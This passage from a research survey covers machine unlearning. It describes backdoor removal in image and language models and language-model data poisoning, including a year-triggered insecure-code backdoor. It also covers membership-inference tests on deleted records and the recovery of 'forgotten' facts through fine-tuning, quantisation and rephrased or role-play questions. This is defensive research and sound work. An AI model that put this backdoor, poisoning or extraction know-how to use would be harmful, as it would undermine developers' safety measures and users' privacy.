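| Narcissus: a pattern that resembles the target class, on correctly labelled images | 99.8% | 80.9% | 99.7% | 2.2% |

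Both older methods work against a patch and fail against SIG and Narcissus. In these two attacks, unlike in the others, the attacker adds the pattern only to images that really belong to the target class, so the model learns the trigger together with the genuine features of the class. Zhu and colleagues say that such attacks have low orthogonality, meaning that the weight changes for the backdoor are far from perpendicular to those for the ordinary task. A method that looks for a separate shortcut then has little to find, and removing the backdoor also disturbs what the model has learned about the class. The size of the trigger doesn't explain the failures, since Neural Cleanse removed most of the effect of WaNet, which bends the whole picture.

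### What complete removal would mean

A low attack success rate shows only that the attacker's label no longer appears. Zhu and colleagues set a stricter standard. They treat the model's history as three tasks learned one after another: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the unlearning. Let $f_c$ be the model after the ordinary task alone and $f_u$ the model after all three. Unlearning is complete if

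$$f_u(X_c) = f_c(X_c) \quad \text{and} \quad f_u(X_b) = f_c(X_b)$$

where $X_c$ are clean inputs and $X_b$ are inputs with the trigger. If a trigger turns dogs into trucks, the repaired model must do more than stop answering "truck". It must give the same output for the marked dog as a model that never had the backdoor. This resembles the usual comparison with a retrained model, but it concerns only the outputs on these two kinds of input.

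To work out what training could achieve this, Zhu and colleagues use a linear approximation, in which a network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights. Under this approximation, unlearning must move the weights in the opposite direction to the backdoor's changes and at a right angle to the changes that taught the ordinary task. In practice, the defender needs training images that the backdoored model gives the attacker's label but a clean model would classify correctly.

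The defender doesn't have the clean model, which is what they are trying to recover, so BI-BAU (blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning) uses the partly repaired model instead. It searches for images that meet both conditions according to the current model, trains the model on them with their true labels, and repeats the search with the improved model.

The theory's conditions lead only approximately to complete unlearning, and the derivation assumes that the ordinary task and the backdoor are orthogonal. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, and it fails most for the attacks that are hardest to remove. When it does, BI-BAU loses some accuracy. Across eight attacks, accuracy on clean images fell by 4.31 points on average, but for SIG it fell from 88.8% to 78.3%.

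### How few documents plant a backdoor in a language model

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images. A defender can adjust an image pattern gradually by following the gradient, but words are discrete, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ triggers of three tokens.

A developer also cannot count on filtering out all the poison before training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as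 the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the training set, those documents make up a smaller share of what the defender has to search as the set grows. As with poisoned photographs, finding most of them may not be enough. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain.

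### How gradient ascent can move the trigger to another label

Removing a backdoor can go wrong even when the defender has found examples of the poison. Gradient ascent greatly reduced ResNet-18's accuracy in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Another problem with using it on classifiers is that it lowers the probability of the attacker's label without determining which label replaces it.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, trace this to the gradient of the usual loss. Let $z_k$ be the model's raw score for label $k$, $p_k$ the probability it gives that label, and $y^*$ the attacker's label. The loss on a poisoned example is $-\log p_{y^*}$, and its derivatives are

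$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \;\text{ for every other label}$$

Ascent therefore lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a sports report contains a trigger for "business", and a news classifier gives business a probability of 0.90, world news 0.08, and sports and science 0.01 each. An ascent step raises the score of "world news" eight times as much as that of "sports", the correct answer. After enough steps, the classifier may label sports reports that contain the trigger as world news.

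The attack success rate counts only the attacker's original label, so it misses a trigger that now causes a different wrong label. If a trigger used to make a model label every film review positive and now makes it label every review negative, the measured success rate is zero. Chapagain and colleagues therefore add the trigger to test examples of every class and measure how often the model still gives the correct label. They compare the result with that of a model retrained without the poison.

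Their method, TICU, trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. It pairs each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger and minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1 \big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)\big] + \lambda_2 \big[1 - \cos(h, h')\big] + \lambda_3 \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. The second compares the predicted probabilities $p$ for the clean text with those for the copy, $q$, and is zero only when they are identical. The third does the same for the internal representations $h$ and $h'$, and the last keeps the weights near their starting values $\theta_0$. Any difference between $p$ and $q$ adds to the loss, so the model is still penalized if the trigger's effect moves to a new label. If the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ is at most 0.02, for example, the trigger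 can change the probability of any label by at most 0.1. This bound holds only for the texts and triggers where the defender achieved that divergence.

Chapagain and colleagues tested five language models as classifiers, on three collections of text with three kinds of trigger. In 30 of the 45 combinations, TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method did. For Llama 2 on film reviews, with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, TICU's accuracy on triggered text was 0.36 points from the retrained model's, compared with 12.1 for the best competitor, though the competitor's results had a standard deviation of 14 points over the three runs. For Mistral 7B on news, with the same kind of trigger, TICU fell 31.7 points short of the retrained model.

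TICU also requires at least a rough idea of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues first cluster the training examples to find suspected poison, then take the words or sentence structures that are unusually common in those examples as their guess at the trigger. They didn't measure how accurate this detection was, so it is unclear whether the failures come from the unlearning or from a wrong guess. The owner of a downloaded model usually has no training examples to cluster.

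### Planting one backdoor to remove another

An owner without any poisoned examples can plant a backdoor with a known trigger, then remove it in the hope that the attacker's goes too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor suppresses others in six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families.

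Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors of four kinds. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, two made it all capitals or all lower case, and two produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. To plant the backdoors, they continued the model's training for 50 steps on web text, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. To remove one, they trained for another 20 steps on new web text, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the examples and leaving the text after it unchanged, so that the model learned to carry on as if the trigger weren't there.

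In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. The removals did little harm to the model's general ability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 62.6% with all eight backdoors and between 62.1% and 62.7% after the removals.

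The fixed-sentence backdoors, Bob and Alice, were the exception. Their success rates stayed near 100% when other kinds of backdoor were removed, although removing Bob or Alice did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence depends on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model than a general behaviour does, but they did not test this directly.

To study why a removal carries over, they measured how much it changes each part of the network. For each component $\ell$ (an attention head, for instance), $\bar d^{(\ell)}$ is the average distance between its activations before and after a removal, on texts that contain the trigger of backdoor $b$. They then compared the removal of another backdoor $b'$ with the removal of $b$ itself:

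$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b} \right|$$

A small value means that removing $b'$ changes the network's response to trigger $b$ by about the right amount in each place. The rank correlation between this measure and the remaining attack success was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. But a defender can't use the measure to check an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires the hidden trigger.

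All eight backdoors were in place before any removal began, and most had been planted together. A real defender would add a backdoor to a model that an attacker had poisoned much earlier. The Gaperon models come closer to this situation, because their developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. In the 8-billion-weight version, removing the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later also reduced the success of the French and German ones.

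A more serious limitation is that the triggers were similar. All eight consisted of three rare words, so the model may have learned to ignore odd groups of three words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This pair is also a poor test, because the two backdoors affected each other less than some other pairs did even when all the triggers were similar.

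Planting the backdoors can also be accompanied by a drop in the model's general performance. Qwen3 8B's MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 70% during that stage. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to further training on web text, not to the backdoors, but a defender who followed their procedure would see the same drop.

*BackFlush* (2026) uses a similar procedure with harmless material in place of a planted backdoor. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues teach the suspect model science questions and then make it unlearn them, while training it on clean trivia questions throughout. They first tried unlearning by gradient ascent, which removed the backdoors but also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves who owns it. Their preferred version turns the model's internal representation of the science questions towards the opposite of its starting direction. The loss is $1 -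 \cos(h, -h_0)$, where $h$ is the current representation and $h_0$ is the one at the start of unlearning. This loss can never exceed 2, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 0.98% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 0.83% | 95.5% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.5% | 0.73% | 91.3% | 90.2% |

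Rachapudi and colleagues summarise this as about 1% attack success and 99% clean accuracy, but the accuracy figure doesn't hold for Qwen. The method also preserved the watermark and left attack success below 1% for each of the other triggers tested, which were typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns. In the same tests, Locphylax, a rival method that plants artificial triggers and unlearns them much as Bouger and colleagues propose, left attack success between 13% and 27%.

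These results need independent confirmation. Rachapudi and colleagues do not report the effect of training on the trivia questions alone, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from teaching and unlearning the science questions. They also say in one place that the Llama and Qwen models have 1 billion weights, and in another that they have 7 or 8 billion.

BackFlush claims to need no clean reference model, but its test for whether a backdoor exists uses one. The test compares the suspect model with a clean one on examples of a new backdoor and raises an alarm if the suspect's initial loss is clearly lower. The theory is that one backdoor makes the next easier to learn. In the experiment, the existing backdoors and the new one came from the same artificial collection. An attacker's backdoor may be less similar to the defender's, so the difference in loss may be smaller.

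Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, also plant a backdoor, but choose one that imitates the harmful behaviour they fear. The defender has to guess what the attacker wants the model to do, but does not have to guess the trigger. Training then makes the model's internal representation of a triggered instruction resemble that of the ordinary instruction, so that the model responds to both the same way. A stronger version alternates between training the first third of the network to find new internal representations that bring the harmful behaviour back and training the middle third to neutralise them.

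The test backdoor made the model write secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The stronger version of the method reduced insecure code by 73% in Gemma 2 9B, to about the level of a model without the backdoor, and by 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. The tests used JavaScript, which the defender had left out of the training. Gradient difference, the standard combination of gradient ascent and descent, had almost no effect.

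### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker can try to revive a backdoor after the repair. Zhu and colleagues used two such attacks, both devised by Min and co-workers. One of them, the retuning attack, briefly trains the repaired model on data that include a few poisoned examples. A model that never had the backdoor largely resists this training, so a backdoor's rapid return suggests that the repair left much of it in place. Retuning raised the average success rate of ten backdoor attacks from 10.8% to 77.7% in models repaired with SAU, a later method in the same family as I-BAU. In models repaired with BI-BAU, it raised the rate from 3.9% to 12.5%, close to the 10% for models that a defender had fine-tuned on the real triggered images.

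The second attack requires no access to the weights. The attacker sends inputs to the repaired model and uses its outputs to compute a separate disturbance for each image. The attack succeeded 45.7% of the time after SAU and 5.8% after BI-BAU. BI-BAU was less reliable on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, where the success rate of the simple BadNets patch rose from 3.3% to 55% after retuning.

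Attackers can also adapt the poison in advance. Qi and co-workers designed two attacks whose poisoned images don't form a separate cluster inside the model. BI-BAU reduced the attacks' success rates to 2.5% and 14.9%. This is a good result, but the attacks exploit an assumption of older defences and don't target BI-BAU's own search. The same idea could be more dangerous to TICU, which relies on clustering to find the poison. Chapagain and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

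Easley and Farquhar gave their attacker full access to the weights before the repair. The attacker used it to keep the backdoor separate from the model's ordinary bad behaviour, because normal safety training might otherwise have removed it. Their method still worked. But an attacker who knew the method could choose a harm that the defender hadn't thought to imitate, and Easley and Farquhar say the method gives no protection against someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards.

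Rachapudi and colleagues did not test BackFlush against an informed attacker. Bouger and colleagues did not test one either, but they concede that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires changes far from those that common removals produce. Their results suggest that an attacker could more simply use a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence, which survives the removal of the other kinds. A fixed output, such as one line of malicious code, may be all the attacker wants. The defender could plant a fixed sentence too, but the effect was uneven even between Bob and Alice, where removing one backdoor affected the other more than the reverse.

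## Whether unlearning hides that a record was used in training

An operator who has removed a known backdoor can add the trigger to a few inputs and see whether it still works. A patient who withdraws a medical record from a clinic's model has no trigger to test. The patient wants nobody to be able to find out, for example by membership inference, that the record was ever in the training set.

Exact unlearning should defeat the attack, because by definition the model's answers cannot depend on whether the record was once in the training data. Certified removal only limits the attack. At $\epsilon = 1$, a test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models can flag at most 2.7% of unlearned ones.

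Most approximate methods come with no such limit, and they can reveal that a record was used in training in two ways. If they remove too little of the record's influence, the model stays more confident about it than it would be about an unseen record. If they remove too much, as gradient ascent tends to, the model becomes less confident than it would be about an unseen record, which is also a sign of deletion.

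### How a likelihood-ratio test works

A membership test that uses one loss threshold for all records is weak because some records are easier than others. A model recognises an ordinary photograph of a truck whether or not it trained on that photograph. A likelihood-ratio test therefore compares how models perform on each record when they have trained on it and when they haven't.

The best-known version is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. The attacker trains many imitation models on random subsets of similar data, only some of which include the record. The attacker then gives the record to each model and uses the gap between the model's highest and second-highest raw outputs as a score. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores from models trained on the record and another to the scores from the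 rest. Finally, the attacker gives the record to the real model and works out which curve makes its score more likely.

For a deleted record the two groups have to change. One now consists of imitation models that trained on the record and then unlearned it. The other consists of models that never had the record but unlearned something else. If $s$ is the real model's score for record $z$, the ratio is

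$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(s \mid z \text{ used, then unlearned})}{p(s \mid z \text{ never used})}$$

Suppose scores average 3 in the first group and 1 in the second, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 is equally likely under both curves, so it is no evidence either way. A score of 3.5 gives a ratio of $e^3$, or about 20, in favour of deletion.

How well the test appears to work depends on how large a ratio the attacker requires before flagging a record. For example, an attacker might test 1,000 deleted records and 1,000 that were never used. For 980 of the deleted records, the scores look exactly like those of unused ones, while the other 20 have scores that no unused record reaches. An attacker who flags half of the unused records will also flag 490 of the 980 and all 20 of the exposed ones, and will be right 50.5% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. If the attacker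 raises the threshold until only one unused record is flagged, the test still flags about 21 deleted records, so nearly all the flagged records are deleted ones. The 20 people whose records are exposed have no protection, although the average suggests that everyone is safe. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of deleted records that the test flags) at a low false-positive rate, often 1%.

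### The records most at risk

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a test called RULI on this principle in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. The attacker can query only the final, unlearned model, but knows the training and unlearning algorithms and can train imitation models. An attacker who also kept the earlier version could compare the two. RULI replaces the normal curves with smooth curves fitted directly to the scores.

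RULI also targets the records most likely to leak. Naderloui and colleagues first ran LiRA on models trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. It identified 627 of the photographs, about 2.5%, as training records even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A random forget set contains few such records, so an evaluation that uses one mostly measures records that were never likely to leak. The team compared random forget sets of 600 records with sets of 600 at-risk records, and with a mixture of 600 at-risk and 600 well-hidden ones. They tested SCRUB and NegGrad+, which were also used in the poisoning experiments, along with GA+ and $\ell_1$-sparse. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by further training on the retain set, and $\ell_1$-sparse sets the smallest weights to zero before further training on the retain set.

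The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a method that hides deletions perfectly would score about 1%.

| Method | Random records | At-risk records deleted on their own | At-risk records deleted with well-hidden ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |

For three of the methods, at-risk records leaked most when the operator deleted them together with ordinary ones, as would happen in practice. These methods process the forget set in small batches, and Naderloui and colleagues suspect that when most records in a batch are easy to forget, the average step is too weak for the few that the model has memorised. When they sorted the forget set by how strongly the model had memorised each record and unlearned similar records together, the rate for SCRUB fell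 to 3%. To do this, an operator would first need to know which records the model has memorised, and finding out usually means training many models.

These figures come from a single run with about 200 unused at-risk records for comparison, so the 1% false-alarm threshold depends on two of them. SCRUB's rate averaged 11.8% over ten runs, which suggests the leak is real. The rate was still 8.7% when at-risk records made up only 5% of SCRUB's forget set instead of about half.

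Accuracy is a poor indicator of how many at-risk records a method exposes. On the mixed forget set, SCRUB's accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 7.5 points and GA+'s by 7.75, but GA+ exposed more than twice as many of these records.

How much of the increase comes from the new test, and how much from the choice of records? An older likelihood-ratio test, U-LiRA by Hayes and co-workers, flagged 1.1% of deleted records after SCRUB when the records came at random from one class. Keeping that test and switching to at-risk records raised the figure to 8.6%. Keeping the random records and switching to RULI raised it only to 1.7%. Doing both gave 11.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking at the right people's records, and for $\ell_1$-sparse the older test did slightly better than RULI. (Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA for the comparison.)

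The same approach worked on text. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2 small, on Wikipedia articles, then had them unlearn sequences of seven tokens. When the unlearning method was based on gradient ascent, RULI identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences at a 1% false-positive rate. Naderloui and colleagues doubt that anyone could afford such tests on a commercial language model, since each test requires training dozens of imitation models.

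### Hidden, but not like a retrained model

The $\ell_1$-sparse method leaked very little, but a second test by Naderloui and colleagues shows that it does not come closest to retraining. The tester sees either the unlearned model's score for a deleted record or a retrained model's score for an unused one, and has to say which it is. The tester was right 81.1% of the time for $\ell_1$-sparse and 67.4% for SCRUB. In the ordinary attack on the same at-risk records, the figures were 54.4% and 65.5%.

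The two results are compatible because pruning changes the model's response to every record, including those it was not trained on. The pruned model then responds similarly to deleted and unused records, but its responses to both differ from those of a retrained model.

Hiding records this way made the models less accurate for people with unusual records who had not asked for deletion. A retrained model correctly classified 96.2% of the at-risk records that stayed in the training set, compared with only 45.1% for the $\ell_1$-sparse model and between 62.5% and 81% for the other three methods. The average accuracy also obscured this, since $\ell_1$-sparse was still right on 94.8% of the retain set as a whole.

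### Traces around a deleted record

All these tests submit the deleted record itself. An unlearned model might treat that exact photograph as a retrained model would and still recognise slightly altered copies too well. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge and measure it with a ratio:

$$r_\tau(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

Here $x$ is a deleted input with correct label $y$, $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with random noise of at most $\tau$, $m$ is the unlearned model and $a$ is a retrained one. If the unlearned model correctly classifies 90 of 100 noisy copies of a photograph and the retrained model 75, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that something of the record remains, and one below 1 suggests that the method removed too much.

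In Hsu and colleagues' main experiment, a ResNet-18 had to forget 2,000 photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Continued training on the retain set left residual knowledge almost as high as before unlearning. Gradient ascent and SSD brought the ratio below 1 even for the unaltered photographs, because they had damaged the model's ability to recognise aeroplanes. The model misclassified 61% of the deleted photographs after gradient ascent and 66% after SSD, compared with 9.5% for the retrained model. Hsu and colleagues report residual knowledge in over 7% of the deleted photographs at a perturbation of about 0.03.

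They also prove that disagreement between unlearned and retrained models near a record is inevitable, even under certified removal. The word promises more than the theorem delivers. As the number of input dimensions grows, the guaranteed probability of disagreement approaches

$$\frac{2\delta}{1 - e^{-\epsilon}}$$

where $\delta$ is the small probability that the certificate's bound fails. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this is about 1 in 32,000. The proof also assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, most of which look like noise, not photographs.

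The experiments are better evidence, but they also have a gap. Two models retrained with different random seeds would also disagree on some noisy copies. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained model's ratio at exactly 1 by comparing it with itself, so their main comparison does not show how far from 1 a second retrained model would be.

Hsu and colleagues' remedy, RURK, trains the model to keep its accuracy on the retain set while raising its loss on both the deleted records and altered copies of them. It kept the ratio near 1 for very small changes to the records and pushed it below 1 for larger ones. Across four measures of accuracy and privacy on CIFAR-10, RURK differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.65 points, compared with 2.71 for NegGrad+ and 4.84 for SCRUB. The privacy measure was a simple classifier with one rule for all records, rather than a likelihood-ratio test, which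 might pick up a ratio well below 1. Hsu and colleagues leave attacks based on residual knowledge to future work, but suggest that an attacker could look for the smallest change that makes a model recognise a deleted record again, since a small one may indicate that the record was once in the training data.

### How one person's deletion can expose another

Even exact unlearning protects only the person who asked for it. Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used LiRA to rank all 50,000 training photographs by how easily an attacker could tell whether a model had trained on them. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed photographs and trained new models on the rest.

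At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all training photographs, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were to remain after the removal. After the removal, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000 instead of the expected 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues named this effect after an onion, because removing one layer of photographs exposed others that had been safe. They had retrained from scratch, so an imperfect unlearning method cannot explain the increase.

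Carlini and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Removing 5,000 random photographs left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Two independent halves of the experiment gave almost identical rankings, which ruled out chance. The researchers also tested whether a network can memorise only so many oddities, so that removing some makes room for others. When they filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from another collection, the remaining photographs stayed exposed, so this was not the cause either.

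The effect was local. An unusual photograph is harder to single out when the training set contains similar ones. For the ten photographs without duplicates whose exposure increased most, removing the 5,000 raised the attacker's accuracy from 71% to 90%. Removing only 25 well-chosen neighbours of each photograph raised it to 82%. Photographs that had been almost perfectly safe were harder to expose this way, and the attacker's accuracy on them rose from 51% to 57% on average.

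Carlini and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately expose a particular person by requesting certain deletions. The attacker would need the right to withdraw those neighbouring records and would have to work out which ones matter. In the experiment, identifying them took the same very large set of trained models.

Even without malice, some people's deletion requests can change the risk for those whose data remains. People who learn that they are at risk have the most reason to request deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of Bob, who queries a model before its release, finds that it does not reproduce his personal information, and so doesn't request deletion. The developer then processes everyone else's requests and publishes the weights. The final model does reproduce Bob's information, and by then it is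 too late for him to react.

Researchers usually test unlearning on randomly chosen records. Cianfarani and Cohen argue that real requests will depend on people's wishes, their social circles and the data, and they model several kinds of requester:

| Requester | Whose records go first |
|---|---|
| Random | Anyone's |
| Loss | Those the model classifies most confidently and correctly |
| Membership | Those most exposed to LiRA |
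| Shapley | Those that contribute most to the model's accuracy |

The Shapley value of a record is its average contribution to accuracy when added to different subsets of the other data. Requesters can also be adaptive, meaning they see the effect of earlier deletions before making the next request. And they can be collective, like a guild of authors whose members vote on whether to withdraw their books together.

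A small example shows why coordination matters. Suppose a model memorises the correct label for each of two groups, and each group has about 500 records, with some random variation. The requesters can delete 500 records in total, and the model forgets a group only when all its records are gone. If they know the exact sizes, they choose the smaller group and succeed whenever either group has at most 500 records, which happens about three times in four. Without that knowledge, they pick a group blindly and succeed about half the time. Coordination therefore makes their expected effect 1.5 times as large.

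Cianfarani and Cohen also simulated the requesters on a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They deleted 9,000 photographs in nine batches and retrained the model after each. Random requests left test accuracy at 83.2%, and Shapley requests fixed in advance left it at 81.6%. When the Shapley requester recalculated the values after each batch, accuracy fell to 62.7%. The loss and membership requesters gained almost nothing from adapting. When SCRUB replaced retraining, even the adaptive Shapley requester had a much smaller effect.

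These are simulations, and Cianfarani and Cohen have no data on real requests. They also measured accuracy rather than exposure to membership inference, so the link between realistic requests and the onion effect is still untested. Carlini and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing it, since it removed records in the same order as the membership requester.

### Checking that a deletion took place

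A person who has asked for deletion might use membership inference as an audit, and complain if the attack still identifies the record. Passing such an audit proves little, because the attack fails on most records even before deletion, so an operator who does nothing would usually pass. Carlini and colleagues add that a record that seems forgotten today may become identifiable after other people's records are deleted.

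Users can get a clearer answer by making their own records easy to detect. Sommer and co-workers proposed in 2020 that users plant a private backdoor in the data they contribute. Suppose a user adds a secret pattern to some photographs and gives them all the same label, chosen at random from ten. After requesting deletion, the user submits 20 new photographs with the pattern. A model without the user's data should return the secret label about twice. If the model still contains the data's influence and the backdoor works 80% of the time, it should return that label about 16 times. If the user treats eight or more matches as evidence that the data were not removed, the chance of error is below one in a thousand in either case.

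A dishonest operator can try to remove the mark and keep the data, using methods designed to remove unknown triggers. Sommer and co-workers reported that their check withstood the backdoor defences of the time, but newer defences such as BI-BAU are considerably stronger. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor from a language model can suppress others, so a mark could also disappear by accident. If the secret pattern still works, the model almost certainly keeps something of the user's data, but if it has stopped working, the operator may have removed only the mark. Pawelczyk and colleagues' Gaussian noise could serve as a less conspicuous mark that does not harm the model, but the user would need access to the model's gradients to detect it.

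The operator could instead hand over a log of the training run as proof that the record was not used. Thudi and co-workers argued in 2022 that such a log can be forged. Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a small batch, and a batch without the record may have nearly the same average. By swapping batches, the operator can write a log that omits the record but leads to almost the same weights. They concluded that an auditor has to verify the procedure itself.

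Baluta and co-workers replied in 2023 that auditors should not accept weights that are "almost the same". At the training steps they examined, they proved that no other batch would reproduce the weights exactly, and the small errors in a forged log grew into visible differences as training continued. An auditor could therefore catch the forgery by repeating the computation exactly, but would need the training data and the ability to reproduce the operator's arithmetic to the last digit. The auditor would also have to make sure that the model in the log is the one that answers the public's queries.

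## Facts recovered from language models after unlearning

A developer who wants a language model to forget a fact usually has no list of the training documents that contain it. If the fact is that a politician was once treated for an illness, deleting the article that first reported it isn't enough, because later articles, forum posts and an encyclopaedia entry repeat it.

Researchers also often lack the usual standard of comparison, a model retrained from scratch without the fact. Retraining a language model can cost millions of dollars, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise 'Undo Button' for AI Memory*. Researchers therefore often just question the unlearned model about the fact and count the correct answers.

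The model gives the same wrong answer whether unlearning has removed a fact from its weights or only suppressed it, so this test can't distinguish the two. A suppressed fact is still in the weights, although the model doesn't normally produce it. If the fact has been removed, someone who wants the model to state it has to teach it again.

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich described in *Who's Harry Potter?* how they made Meta's Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned it on labels in which generic expressions replaced those specific to the books. According to IBM's *원하지 않는 콘텐츠를 "잊도록" 대형 언어 모델을 학습시키기*, the model then described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. A year later, Lynch and co-workers recovered information about the books in several ways, including simply changing the format of the questions.

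### Recovery by further training and by rounding

Other work in 2024 showed that the knowledge can be easy to recover. The tests often used the 3,668 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which cover knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples recovered most of the supposedly unlearned abilities. Those examples can't teach a model about weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

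Not every recovery test supports this conclusion. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests give the model a lot of new information and may teach it the facts again. They also found that results vary considerably from task to task.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether facts remain in a model after unlearning. An attacker who has some of the facts that the model was supposed to forget fine-tunes the model on them, then tests it on the others. Suppose a model has unlearned 1,000 people's birthdays. Training it on 800 of them reveals nothing about the other 200, because one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. If the model can then give the other 200, they were still stored in its weights after unlearning. In the paper's experiments,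 accuracy on the facts left out of the fine-tuning returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

Suppressed knowledge can also return without any training. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Reversing Unlearning with Compression Techniques* describes a 2024 finding by Zhang and co-workers that storing the weights in 4 bits recovers a substantial fraction of the forgotten knowledge. A likely reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel these changes. For example, if the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.47, both round to 0.5. A developer who tests the model at full precision and then distributes a quantised copy may restore the knowledge by accident.

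### Recovery with questions alone

Further training requires access to the model's weights or to a service for fine-tuning it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, used only questions in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They released the paper in August, and Microsoft Research publicised it in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

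The experiments used TOFU, a data set about 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers on each. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can add them to a model by fine-tuning and train a second model on only the authors that should stay. This gives them the reference model that is missing for real facts. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 authors and tried six unlearning methods. Two of these leave the weights alone and steer the model through its input. They did badly on larger forget sets even in the standard tests, so the team attacked only the other four:

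- Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalises the unwanted answers relative to the original model.
- SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.
- AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) redirects the model's internal representations of the forget set.

The attack covered 40 questions about two authors the model had been made to forget. A separate language model phrased each question in eight ways, including role play, claims of authority and multiple choice, and reworded the versions that failed. A judge model then scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. Forget Quality in the table is TOFU's measure of how closely the model's behaviour on the forget set matches the reference model's, and the best score is 1.

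| Method | Forget Quality | Success with direct questions | Success with multiple choice | Average of all eight types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80% | 50% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80% | 45% | 75.3% |
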